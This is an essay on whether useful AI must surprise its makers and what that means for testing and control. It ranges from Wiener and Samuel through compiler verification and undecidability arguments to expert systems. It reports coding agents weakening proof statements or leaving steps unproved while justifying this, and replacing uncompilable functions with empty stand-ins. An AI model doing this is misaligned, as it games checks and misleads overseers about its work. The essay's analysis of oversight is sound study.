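# Must a useful AI produce results its makers did not anticipate? What the answer means for evaluation and control

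## The argument that a useful machine must surprise its makers

People use artificial intelligence (AI) partly to save work they know how to do, and partly to get results they could not have reached alone, such as a proof of an open conjecture or a drug candidate no chemist had considered. They also want to know, before they switch a system on, what it can do and what it will not do. People have asked whether these two wishes conflict for nearly as long as they have had the idea of a computer. If a machine is useful because it produces results its makers did not foresee, they may also fail to foresee its mistakes, and may have no way to test it properly or keep it within limits.

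### Surprise and origination

The dispute goes back to a remark by Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she published an English translation of L. F. Menabrea's account of the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but not built. In *Notes by the Translator*, she described the Engine more fully and assessed what it could not do. In Note G, which the notebook *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints, she warned against "exaggerated ideas" of the Engine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

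In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test in which a human questioner tries to tell a computer from a person. Lovelace's remark was among the objections he considered. He restated it as the claim that machines never take us by surprise, and replied that they often surprised him because his own calculations were hurried or incomplete, and their results exposed his mistakes. In a BBC broadcast the next year, he went further and said that if a programme led a machine to do something interesting "which we had not anticipated", he would credit the machine with originating it rather than say that the behaviour had been implicit in the programme all along.

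Delacroix (2021) argues in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality* that Turing changed the subject from origination to surprise, which Lovelace's notes never mention. The two only sometimes coincide. An artist may work by new methods without surprising anyone, and a performer may astonish an audience by exactly following instructions written to have that effect. Delacroix classes Turing's own surprises as trivial because they come from the limits on how much data a person can store and process. A non-trivial surprise makes people question their understanding of themselves or their surroundings, and even a rainbow can do that. Origination, on her account, requires more. An agent must be able to question and change the rules it works under, whereas a chess computer only applies them, and other people must build some practice on what the agent produces. By that standard, she judged in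 2021 that Lovelace was right about computers.

Delacroix's reading of Lovelace is better than Turing's, but Turing's version is more useful to someone who has to test or restrain a machine. That person needs to know whether anybody could have said beforehand what the output would be, not whether the machine originated it. Here, the *operator* is whoever builds, instructs or runs a system and answers for its results. An *unanticipated result* is an output that the operator could not have stated beforehand, whether or not the operator can recognise it as right afterwards. A *novel result* is one that nobody had reached before. Like most of what computers print, Turing's corrected sums were unanticipated but not novel.

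### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Norbert Wiener brought control into the dispute in 1960 with *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*. He was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had written the book that gave its name to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put into it. He also rejected the reassurance people drew from that belief, that they could interfere with a machine or change its policy whenever they liked. Machines, he wrote, "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and this can make them both effective and dangerous.

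Wiener's main reason was time. He granted that people may in principle come to understand every element of a machine's behaviour. But this may take years, and by then the machine has finished its task and criticism no longer matters. An off switch is little use to an operator who cannot tell when to press it. Wiener compared the operator to a driver whose car hits the wall before he can react to seeing it, and to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles but cannot stand because he gets no information about the position of his body.

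Wiener thought that learning made the delay worse. His example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM, which adjusted its strategy from the record of past games until it could beat Samuel. Wiener concluded that machines like this escape the completely effective control of their makers. "Escape" is a strong word for this example, because although the program made choices Samuel did not foresee, all of them were moves in a checkers game.

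Wiener's examples of harm have little to do with originality. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a learning machine that controlled the button in a nuclear war. Its makers could not train it on real wars, so they would use war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might secure "a nominal victory on points" and destroy the nation. The points are a *proxy*, a measurable score that stands in for what the operator wants. Wiener's advice, which is sound whether or not the machine is inventive, was that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it is running should make certain beforehand that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

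Wiener's passage on slavery bears most directly on usefulness. A slaveholder wants a slave to be intelligent enough to help, but also obedient. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," Wiener wrote, and he supposed that many clever Greek philosophers had in practice ruled the less intelligent Romans who owned them. The analogy supports the argument less than it seems to. The Greek slaves had interests of their own that could conflict with their masters', and Wiener did not show that a machine acquires such interests by becoming better at its work. His claim is also only about complete intelligence and complete subservience, so it leaves open how much of each a machine can have together, which a builder would want to know.

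Readers encountered these worries during a period of rapid automation. According to Hong's *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004), American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later, and Wiener's essay came to represent a new way of thinking about people and machines.

Samuel answered in *Science* on 16 September 1960, under the heading "A Refutation". He wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the passage but omits an aside from the quoted sentence, "Wiener to the contrary", which Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* includes. Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to show belong to the programmer, who either specified them in advance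 or set the rules from which they follow. He thought that anyone who denied this must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as their machines.

Samuel and Wiener were largely addressing different questions. Samuel was describing where a program's outputs come from, while Wiener was describing what people can know about those outputs in time to act, and both descriptions fit the checkers program. A short program that prints the millionth decimal digit of pi shows the difference. The digit follows from the rule its author wrote, so in Samuel's sense the output contains nothing the author did not put in. The author still cannot say what the digit will be until the program has run.

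Samuel and Wiener did disagree about what follows for control. Samuel called the goals that a machine derives from its instructions "subsidiary intentions", which suggests that the programmer intended them too. Wiener's bottle factory is a counterexample, because the surplus follows strictly from the owner's rule but the owner wants none of it. Tracing an output back to an instruction may settle who should answer for it, but it doesn't show whether the operator could have stopped it.

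Samuel had not changed his mind by 1981. In comments sent to P. R. Masani of the University of Pittsburgh, Samuel (1981) wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", called his fears "largely unjustified", and complained of people who were "flaying the computer for man's failings". Two decades without the catastrophe Wiener feared are some evidence for Samuel's view, but only about machines that mostly ran instructions people had written out. Samuel's 1960 claim that a machine can do nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed is less convincing now. The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines an AI system as one that learns from data or experience to perform tasks without explicit instructions for doing so. If we stretch "put in" to cover the training data and the training procedure, Samuel's sentence stays true but offers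 no assurance about what the trained system will do.

### The argument in premises

Engineers have often treated reliability and useful surprise as rivals. In *Conceptive Artificial Intelligence*, Kazakçı (2014), writing from design research, observed that builders put reliability first and that reliability requires predictable performance. On a project as expensive as the Curiosity rover, hardly anyone would want a system that could surprise its builders. He thought that AI researchers, by fixing tasks in advance and optimising for them, had also given up on systems that might pleasantly surprise their builders.

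Set out step by step, the modern argument for a conflict goes like this:

1. A result that the operator could have stated beforehand saves labour at most.
2. Insight is more than saved labour, so a system that gives insight must give unanticipated results.
3. Nobody can compare an unanticipated result with an expected answer, because the operator has no expected answer.
4. Therefore nobody can fully evaluate a system that gives insight, and nobody can set reliable bounds on it.

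The argument has some merit. Developers commonly test AI systems on questions whose answers they already know, but an open problem has no known answer to check against. A system that does well on these tests may therefore do badly on the open problems people bought it to solve.

However, much depends on what "could have stated" means. If it means given unlimited time and paper, Samuel could have worked out by hand every move his program would make. Hardly any output of a deterministic program would then be unanticipated, and the labour in "saves labour at most" could amount to several lifetimes. If it means in practice, before the machine has run, then even a company's payroll total is unanticipated. The practical meaning is the right one for questions of control because, as Wiener argued, understanding that comes after the event cannot prevent it. But under this meaning a pocket calculator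 routinely gives unanticipated results, although calculators are not hard to test or contain.

A defender of the argument will answer that a calculator gives no insight. Kazakçı makes a similar distinction for logical deduction. A program can derive *Q* from *P* and "if *P* then *Q*", and someone may learn a fact from it, but the program has only brought out what the premises already contained and has created no new object. This distinction is reasonable, but it does not support the conclusion, because the argument connects insight to danger only through the claim that insightful results are unanticipated. If people can easily test and contain a machine that produces unanticipated results, the defender has to explain what else about insight would make a machine dangerous.

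The argument has gaps at two steps. One is the step from "not known in advance" to "not checkable". Few people can say offhand which two whole numbers, both greater than 1, multiply to give 8,051, but anyone given the answer 83 and 97 can check it by multiplying them. They do not need an expected answer because they have a *specification*, a statement of what counts as a correct output that is precise enough to test an output against, and a *checker*, a procedure or person that decides whether an output is acceptable without having to produce it. Here the checker is multiplication, which is far easier than finding the factors.

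Many valuable results cannot be checked this way. A government that follows advice on its pension system will see the effects only decades later, mixed with the effects of everything else that happened meanwhile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, goes further and argues that people could not check a very capable system's most important plans. So people can check an arithmetic result they did not know in advance, but they may not be able to check a strategy. Most of what people want AI for falls between these two cases.

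Even a good checker does not make the system itself predictable. A program that has factored a thousand numbers correctly may fail on the next one. An operator who checks every answer can tolerate such failures, because the checker stops wrong answers. But if the operator checks only a sample, because checking costs money or the answers come too fast, they have to predict from past performance whether the unchecked answers are right, and the complaint about missing answer keys applies again.

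The other gap in the argument is between unanticipated results and unanticipated kinds of action. An operator may be unable to predict a checkers program's next move but still know that it will be a move in checkers. The argument concludes that nobody can bound the system, but none of its premises concern what the system can act on. Wiener made the same leap from unforeseen moves to an escape from control.

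### Results, behaviour and scope

Aguirre provides terms for this second gap. He argues against building AI that is at once autonomous, general and superhuman, partly because such a system would be unpredictable in ways that ordinary software is not. He distinguishes a system's results (its actual outputs) from its behaviour (the sorts of things it does) and its scope (the domains in which it operates). People often write conventional software because they cannot predict its results, but its behaviour and scope are generally what the designers intended.

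Aguirre gives the example of a strong chess program. No human can predict all its moves, since anyone who could would be able to beat it, but it generally does nothing except play chess. Aguirre puts narrow AI, which developers train for one task or a small family of tasks, in the same class as conventional software because its results may be unpredictable but its behaviour and scope are not. With general-purpose AI, all three can be unpredictable. OpenAI's developers trained the language model GPT-4 to generate text accurately, and it acquired many abilities that they had neither predicted nor intended. Aguirre's explanation is that the training text contains the outputs of many different tasks, so a model has to learn to perform those tasks to predict the text well.

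Aguirre also distinguishes several sources of unpredictability. Mathematicians have proved that there is, in general, no way to tell what an algorithm will do without running it. AI systems also commonly include some randomness, so the same input can give different outputs. Both can be true of a system whose possible actions are known in advance, such as a program that can only make chess moves. Aguirre considers the appearance of unexpected abilities in training the most important source for safety, because the operator then does not know even what types of thing the system can do.

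This is a better argument for a conflict than the numbered one, but it is narrower because it applies only to the way developers now make general-purpose systems. Aguirre calls these systems unpredictable "in practice and even in principle", but he allows in the same passage that people could in principle build AI with guaranteed limits on its behaviour. The unpredictability he describes is therefore a drawback of one method of building AI. The chess program suggests that, in some fields, insight does not require that method.

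Aguirre's notion of scope is also too narrow to serve as a complete bound. He places AI systems on a range from passive ones, which provide information for a user to act on, to autonomous agents, which act with little outside oversight. From here on, *scope* means the range of subjects, actions and effects open to a system. A general-purpose model in a chat window can write about a vast range of subjects but take few actions, and its words may reach only one reader, who decides what to do with them. The same model with a bank password covers the same subjects but could do more harm. An operator who cannot narrow what a system knows about can often still limit what it is connected to, although a reader who trusts the system may act on its bad ideas.

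### Four questions for each case

Compilers, game-playing programs, laboratory tools and the other systems in the cases ahead all give their operators something unanticipated. They differ in how much trouble this causes, and four questions bring out the differences:

- What did the operator fix in advance?
- What did the operator leave to the system?
- How did anyone check the result?
- What could a wrong result affect?

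We can tell whether unforeseen results came with unforeseen kinds of action by looking at what the operator fixed and what they left open. How the results were checked shows whether it mattered that no one had an expected answer. How much harm a wrong result could do is a separate question, because an operator may reasonably accept a weak check when an error would waste an afternoon but refuse the same check when an error could kill people.

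Wiener's bottle factory is a convenient test of the argument set out in premises. The owner chose the product and set maximum productivity as the target, but left the quantity to the machine. His only check was the market, and he learned its results six months late. He could lose his business if the machine got the quantity wrong. Yet the factory made only bottles, so according to the argument, its narrow scope should have made it about as safe as a machine can be. A weekly count of unsold stock, read by someone with the authority to halt the line, would have saved the owner without changing the machine's ability to invent.

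## Compilers: unforeseen output that must match a full specification

A compiler translates source code, which programmers write in a language such as C, into machine code, the instructions that a particular processor can run. Most compilers also optimise, rearranging the work so that the machine code runs faster or takes up less memory. Nearly all of this machine code is unanticipated, and programmers rarely read it. They use it anyway, even in aircraft, because the source code already specifies what the machine code must do.

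Compilers surprised their makers from the beginning. John Backus led a team at IBM that spent more than two years on the first FORTRAN compiler before sending it to customers in April 1957. When the compiler began to produce fragments of programs, the team were often astonished by changes that made the programs efficient but that they would not have thought to make. The machine code contained jumps that matched no statement in the source. The same loop statement might produce many instructions in one place and none in another.

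Some of these changes concerned tables of numbers. Suppose a table is stored in memory column by column, with *K* numbers in each column. The obvious way to find the number in row *I* and column *J* is to multiply *J* by *K*, add *I*, and count that far from a fixed starting point. But when a loop moves along a row, *J* goes up by one each time, so the position goes up by *K*, and one addition can replace the multiplication. The FORTRAN compiler made this replacement wherever it could determine that loops controlled *I* and *J*.

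The engineers who wrote that part of the compiler could still work out afterwards what it had done. For months after the release, customers reported errors by telegram and the team sent out correction cards. Customers could notice an error without having foreseen the machine code, as long as they knew what the source program was supposed to do.

### What counts as a correct translation

Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, defines correct translation in terms of observable behaviour. A program's behaviour consists of its inputs and outputs, together with whether it finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong" by attempting an operation that has no defined meaning. Write *S* for the source program, *C* for the compiled one, and *S* ⇓ *B* for "*S* can run with behaviour *B*". The compiler preserves the program's semantics, or meaning, if:

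for every behaviour *B*, if *C* ⇓ *B* then *S* ⇓ *B*.

The compiled program may behave only in ways that the source program allows. It need not be capable of all of them, because languages leave some choices open. C, for example, allows the parts of an expression to be evaluated in several orders. A compiler may choose one order, and the compiled program then has fewer possible behaviours than the source.

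Leroy also restricts the condition to source programs that cannot go wrong. A compiler can speed up a program by deleting a division whose result is never used. But if the divisor is zero, the source program goes wrong and the compiled program does not. Without the restriction, the condition would forbid this harmless deletion.

This is a full specification because it defines which results are acceptable for every input. It leaves the choice of instructions to the compiler, so the compiler can produce code nobody expected.

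A small example shows how strange correct code can look. Take two whole numbers, *x* and *y*, each stored in eight binary digits (bits), so that each lies between 0 and 255. The obvious way to average them is to add them and halve the sum. For 200 and 100 the sum is 300, which does not fit in eight bits. The processor keeps only the remainder after division by 256, which is 44, and half of that is 22. The following formula gives the right answer and never needs more than eight bits:

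(*x* AND *y*) + ((*x* XOR *y*) shifted right by one)

AND puts a 1 wherever both numbers have a 1. XOR puts a 1 wherever exactly one of them does. Shifting right by one drops the last bit, which halves the number and rounds down.

| Step | Bits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | 11001000 | 200 |
| *y* | 01100100 | 100 |
| *x* AND *y* | 01000000 | 64 |
| *x* XOR *y* | 10101100 | 172 |
| XOR shifted right by one | 01010110 | 86 |
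| 64 + 86 | 10010110 | 150 |

The formula works because adding two binary numbers counts a position twice if both numbers have a 1 there and once if only one does. So *x* + *y* = 2(*x* AND *y*) + (*x* XOR *y*), and halving both sides gives the formula. Few programmers would write it, but a reader can check it with that line of algebra. A computer can also check it for eight-bit numbers by trying all 65,536 pairs. 64-bit numbers have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs, too many to try, but the algebra holds for numbers of any length.

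A compiler cannot always use the better formula, because semantic preservation requires the machine code to do what the programmer wrote, including any mistakes. In a language where eight-bit sums wrap around, a program that adds 200 and 100 and halves the result must give 22, so the compiler cannot substitute a formula that gives 150. The substitution is correct only if the source program computes the true average, for instance by doing the sum in sixteen bits.

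### Code found by search

An ordinary optimiser applies transformations that people devised one by one, and the FORTRAN team was surprised by what those transformations did in combination. Massalin's superoptimizer of 1987 used no such transformations. Given a small function, it generated instruction sequences for a Motorola processor, shortest first, ran them on test inputs and kept those that gave the right outputs.

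One sequence it found computes the sign of a number, giving 1 for a positive number, 0 for zero and −1 for a negative one. A programmer would normally test for the three cases. The superoptimizer's version has four instructions and no tests:

1. Double the number, which pushes its sign bit into a one-bit store called the carry.
2. Subtract another register from itself and subtract the carry, which leaves −1 there for a negative number and 0 for any other.
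3. Negate the doubled number, taking the carry into account, which sets the carry to 1 unless the original number was zero.
4. Double the −1 or 0 from step 2 and add the carry.

A negative number gives −2 + 1 = −1, zero gives 0 + 0 = 0, and a positive number gives 0 + 1 = 1. Passing the tests did not prove that the sequence was right for every number, but it has only four instructions, so a person can work through it. Each added instruction multiplies the number of candidate sequences, so exhaustive search is practical only for very short programs.

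In 2023 Google DeepMind's AlphaDev used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to search further than exhaustive methods could. It found faster routines for sorting very short lists, and the maintainers of LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler software, accepted them into their standard C++ library. Routines like these are easier to check than they look. If a routine just compares and moves items, only their order can affect what it does, so for three items, thirteen test cases, counting ties, cover every possible input.

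A machine can find code that no person had written before, and people can still check it completely if the task is small and the specification covers every case. Whole programs are harder to check, and engineers have developed several ways to check the compilers that produce them.

### Proof, validation and random testing

The most thorough method is to prove the compiler correct. Leroy and his colleagues did this with CompCert, a C compiler for critical software. They wrote most of it in Coq, a program that checks each step of a proof that people write. They proved that if CompCert returns machine code for any source program, the code preserves the program's semantics. For each stage of translation, they first proved the easier direction, that every behaviour of a safe source program is also a behaviour of the compiled program. They then proved that the machine code is deterministic, meaning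 it has only one behaviour in given circumstances, which implies the converse they needed.

The theorem rules out CompCert producing wrong code without a warning, but it allows the compiler to report an error instead of returning code. Leroy points out that a compiler that always failed would count as verified, although it would be useless, so people still have to test whether the compiler accepts the programs they care about.

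CompCert's users give up some speed. According to *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021), its moderate level of optimisation puts off developers of less critical software. Developers adapted seL4, an operating-system kernel with its own correctness proof, so that CompCert could compile it, but the resulting code was too slow. CompCert compares better in avionics, where the usual alternative is an ordinary compiler with nearly all its optimisations switched off.

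Translation validation leaves the compiler unproved and checks each translation afterwards. A separate program, the validator, compares the source with the compiled code and accepts the code only if it can establish that they have the same meaning. Leroy shows that an unproved compiler with a proved validator gives as strong a guarantee as a proved compiler. This approach is worthwhile when the validator is smaller and simpler than the compiler. If the validator rejects an optimisation, the compiler can use the code from before the optimisation, which is slower but correct.

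A validator that accepts only code it can prove correct must reject some good code, because no method can settle every case. Alive2, a 2021 tool that checks LLVM's optimisations with an automatic prover, instead follows loops for only a limited number of iterations, so it can miss an error that appears later.

Random testing can find compiler bugs without a proof or a validator. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah described Csmith, which generates random C programs, each with one defined result, and runs them through several compilers. If the compiled versions of a program print different results, at least one compiler is wrong, so testers don't need to know the right result beforehand. The team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code without warning on some valid programs.

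CompCert did much better than the others. Yang and colleagues found errors in parts of it that the proof did not then cover, but about six years of processor time spent on testing revealed none in the proved optimising stages. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* likewise says that CompCert lacks the bugs compilers usually have in those stages. The test results are useful support for the proof because they come from running real compiled programs, whereas the proof concerns mathematical models of C and the processor.

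An AI system has since written a compiler together with its proofs. In *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler*, Rinard (2026) describes supervising the coding agent Claude Code for 34 days while it produced Axon, a compiler for a small new language. The agent proved the basic translation correct in Lean, another proof assistant. For the optimisations, it used a form of translation validation in which each optimisation supplies evidence, called a certificate, to a checker that has been proved correct. Rinard did not read the verified code. Because the checker would reject any bad result, the agent could write and deploy a new method for assigning values to registers, the processor's small, fast storage slots, within several minutes.

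Testing still found a bug that a proof could easily have missed, when a test program gave a different result from its reference version. Axon was putting values into register x18, which Apple's macOS reserves for its own use. The agent's model of the machine covered the hardware but not the operating system, so it did not rule this out.

When a proof was hard, the agent also sometimes weakened the theorem's conclusion, added assumptions or left steps unproved, and gave reasons why this was acceptable. A proof assistant will flag a missing step but not a weakened theorem, which may well be true, so a person has to read the theorem's statement. The agent also wrote the definition of the Axon language and the machine model that the proofs rely on. Rinard is right that a proof can spare people from reading the code it covers, but they still have to read these definitions. He himself says that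 audits can be essential for specifications.

### Claims that nobody can verify safety

Validators reject some correct code because no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether one preserves the meaning of the other. Some writers have used undecidability results like this one to argue that nobody can verify the safety of an advanced AI.

Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

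Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. For any program *T* and input *I*, one can write a new program that runs *T* on *I* and then performs a harmful action. The new program does harm only if *T* stops, so a procedure that could detect harm could also determine whether *T* stops. Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every *T* and *I*. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any person, must be able to run any program, and they conclude that nobody can compute whether it is safe to let such a machine act.

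The proof is sound, but the conclusion goes too far. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, replies that Rice's theorem concerns a procedure for arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. They can write a particular program in a way that lets them verify it, and they could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs as part of its work. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

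Whether compiled code preserves the meaning of its source program is undecidable in general. Leroy's team nevertheless proved that it does for every program CompCert successfully compiles, which they could do because they wrote the compiler and the proof together. A validator handles undecidability differently, by approving only code it can prove correct and rejecting the rest, including some correct code.

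Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the appeal to formal verification and answered that it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty must take in the state of the world. This is a reasonable doubt about how far verification can reach, but it is not a theorem. Their proof also treats running *T* as harmless in itself, because a Turing machine, the idealised computer of the theory, has no contact with the outside world. So even in their argument, a computation can be unpredictable without being dangerous. The danger comes from the harmful action the program takes after running *T*, and whether it can take that action is a matter of scope.

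Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. He uses Rice's theorem to conclude that no algorithm can always tell in advance whether a system will stay safe through its next change. He argues that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a permanent safety certificate. He grants that people can in principle check a single fixed, finite system, though the check may take impossibly long. He also grants that his theorems do not show any actual system to be unsafe.

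Gumbau Mezquita's objection to cautious checkers is weaker. He argues that a checker that rejects acceptable systems gives no extra ground for trust. Compiler validators reject some acceptable code, yet an engineer can still trust the code they approve. A self-modifying system could follow the same rule, adopting a new version only with a proof that it is safe and otherwise keeping the old one. It would miss some safe improvements, a drawback Gumbau Mezquita notes when he discusses schemes that require a proof before each action. He also argues that any checker that finishes can inspect only a limited part of a system's behaviour, so a system could behave well there and badly elsewhere. That is true of testing, but a proof can cover untested cases, as the algebra behind the averaging formula does for 64-bit numbers that nobody has tried.

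In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) also start from Rice's theorem, but they use it to argue for building AI differently. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs meet a given standard. But people can build models from a finite set of operations already proved aligned, much as Leroy's team proved each stage of CompCert correct and then combined the proofs.

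Whether this helps with AI depends on the standard the output must meet. Leroy could define semantic preservation in one line, and that definition covers everything a compiler is meant to do. Nobody has a comparable definition of harm. In the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, harm is a labelled operation in the program's language, but real harm has no label in the code. Developers also do not build today's general-purpose models from parts that have been proved correct. The impossibility theorems do not rule out verified AI, but they do not provide the specification it would need.

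### What a full specification leaves out

Even a compiler's specification leaves some things out, including how long the compiled program takes to run. If a program checks a password of eight lower-case letters, and an attacker learns from a refusal only that the guess was wrong, there are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possibilities to try. But if the program compares the letters in order and stops at the first wrong one, a guess with a correct first letter takes slightly longer to fail. The attacker can then find the letters one at a time, in at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses, plus repeats to average out noise in the timing.

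A careful programmer therefore has the program compare all eight letters every time. An optimising compiler may undo this precaution, because the later comparisons cannot change the answer once one letter is wrong. Both versions give the same outputs for the same inputs, so the translation is correct by Leroy's definition, which does not count running time as behaviour. To rule out the change, somebody has to first recognise that timing matters, then add it to the specification and prove a stronger theorem.

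Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, raised a different problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described how to alter a C compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a back door that accepted a password of his choosing. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would find this alteration, so he added a second one that inserted both alterations whenever the compiler compiled a C compiler. He could then delete them from the source. The altered compiler would still produce a corrupted compiler from the clean source, and nobody could discover the back door by reading the source of the compiler or the login program.

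A proof about source code does not remove this problem. To produce a working version of CompCert, Leroy's team had Coq generate a Caml program, which another compiler then had to translate. Anyone who relies on CompCert therefore also relies on that compiler and on Coq. One defence is to compile the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler is clean and no step involves chance, the final file should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. Like Csmith, this check works because it uses a second compiler that is unlikely to share the first one's faults.

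### The port of Bun, with tests in place of a specification

Most software, including Bun, has no specification as complete as a compiler's. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated its 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to the language Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Without such a specification, their operator had to judge the result by other means. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes Claude, the AI model that did the work. He therefore has an interest in the translation's success, but he gives an unusually detailed account of its mistakes.

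He wanted the port because many of Bun's bugs came from memory that the program released too early, released twice or never released. Zig programmers manage memory by hand, while the Rust compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. The old program could not serve as a full specification for the new one, because he wanted to remove its crashes and leaks. He chose the architecture in advance and, with Claude, wrote a guide to turning Zig patterns into Rust ones. The agents, about 64 copies of Claude at a time, then wrote the code.

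The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which was written in TypeScript and so could run against both versions. On one Linux system the suite had 60,624 tests, which made about 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner merged the port after every test passed on six platforms, and he reports that nobody had skipped or deleted any tests.

Other copies of Claude reviewed the code. Each reviewer saw only the proposed change, without the writer's reasoning, and was told to assume that the change was wrong. One reviewer noticed that new code, which had compiled and looked plausible, released a block of memory while a library was still using it. Sumner also read much of the code, compared it with the original, and watched for problems in how the agents worked. When he asked them to get every part to compile, they replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins, and he had to change their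 instructions. The reviewers were useful, but because they were copies of the model that wrote the code, they may be more likely to miss its errors than the competing compilers in Csmith's tests are to share each other's.

By 8 July the team had fixed all 19 faults that it knew the port had introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different. For example, Zig runs any code inside an assertion, a statement that something ought to be true, but the Rust form that the agents chose is removed from released builds. One assertion in Bun added a file to the list that the development server uses to determine what to reload. After the port, this step ran in debugging builds but not in released ones, which broke live reloading in some projects. Anyone attempting a proof of semantic preservation would have had to deal with this difference.

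In another case an agent left a placeholder value of 64 for the size of a storage block. This cut the number of long file names Bun could track from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects ran into the limit. The tests could also err in the opposite direction, by failing code that had improved. One required Bun to report an error on reading a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version used less memory per level than the old program and read the file successfully, so it failed the test.

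By Sumner's account, the port was a clear improvement. The new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one. After 2,000 runs of one build task, it was holding 609 megabytes of memory, compared with 6,745 for the old version. But the count of 19 faults comes from the team that made the port, and it includes only faults found in less than two months. Later random testing of the parts of Bun that read code and data files led to about 15 more fixes.

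When Sumner wrote, Bun's users could get the port only as a preview, but Anthropic had been shipping it inside Claude Code since 17 June. The programmer Willison (2026) found Bun 1.4.0 in his own copy of Claude Code when the latest public release was 1.3.14. A fault in the port could therefore reach anyone who used Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on its users' computers.

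## Expert systems: conclusions drawn from rules that people wrote

A doctor often has to treat meningitis before the laboratory has identified the microbe. No equivalent of source code or a test suite defines the right prescription, so the doctor relies on training and experience. In the 1970s programmers began to write such experience down as rules for a computer to apply, in programs they called expert systems. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes the usual design, in which most of the interesting behaviour comes from knowledge that experts have put into words and the program stores explicitly. Although the builders could read every rule, they could not say what the program would conclude about a patient they had never heard of.

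### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN to advise doctors on antibiotics, first for blood infections and later for meningitis. Under one of its several hundred rules, if an organism is gram-positive (it keeps a violet dye in a standard laboratory test), is round, and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.7, that it is a streptococcus.

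MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, which means working from the conclusion it needed towards the facts that would support it:

1. The program started with the goal of choosing a treatment, which depends on which organisms are likely.
2. It found the rules that identify organisms and made each of their conditions a new goal.
3. If other rules could establish a condition, it tried those rules in the same way.
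4. If none could, it put a question to the doctor, such as whether the organism grew in chains.

The doctor could type WHY at any question to see the rule MYCIN was trying to apply, and type WHY again to see the goal that rule served. After a conclusion, typing HOW listed the rules that had led to it. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) also wrote that specialists could easily correct and update the program's knowledge.

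These answers accurately recorded the program's steps but did not justify its rules. One rule withheld the antibiotic tetracycline from young children because it stains growing teeth. WHY could display the rule, but not that reason. A doctor wondering whether to make an exception for a very sick child had to find the reason elsewhere.

Few medical findings settle a diagnosis alone, so MYCIN gave each conclusion a certainty factor between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Shortliffe and his colleague Bruce Buchanan devised the method for MYCIN, and according to *The Certainty-Factor Model*, an encyclopedia entry, it became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems. If two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors *a* and *b*, the combined factor is:

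*a* + *b*(1 − *a*)

The first rule, with factor *a*, leaves a distance of 1 − *a* to certainty, and the second, with factor *b*, covers a fraction *b* of that distance. Factors of 0.6 and 0.5 therefore give 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. A third rule with a factor of 0.5 would raise the total to 0.9. The total for two rules equals *a* + *b* − *ab*, so their order makes no difference. The total never exceeds 1.

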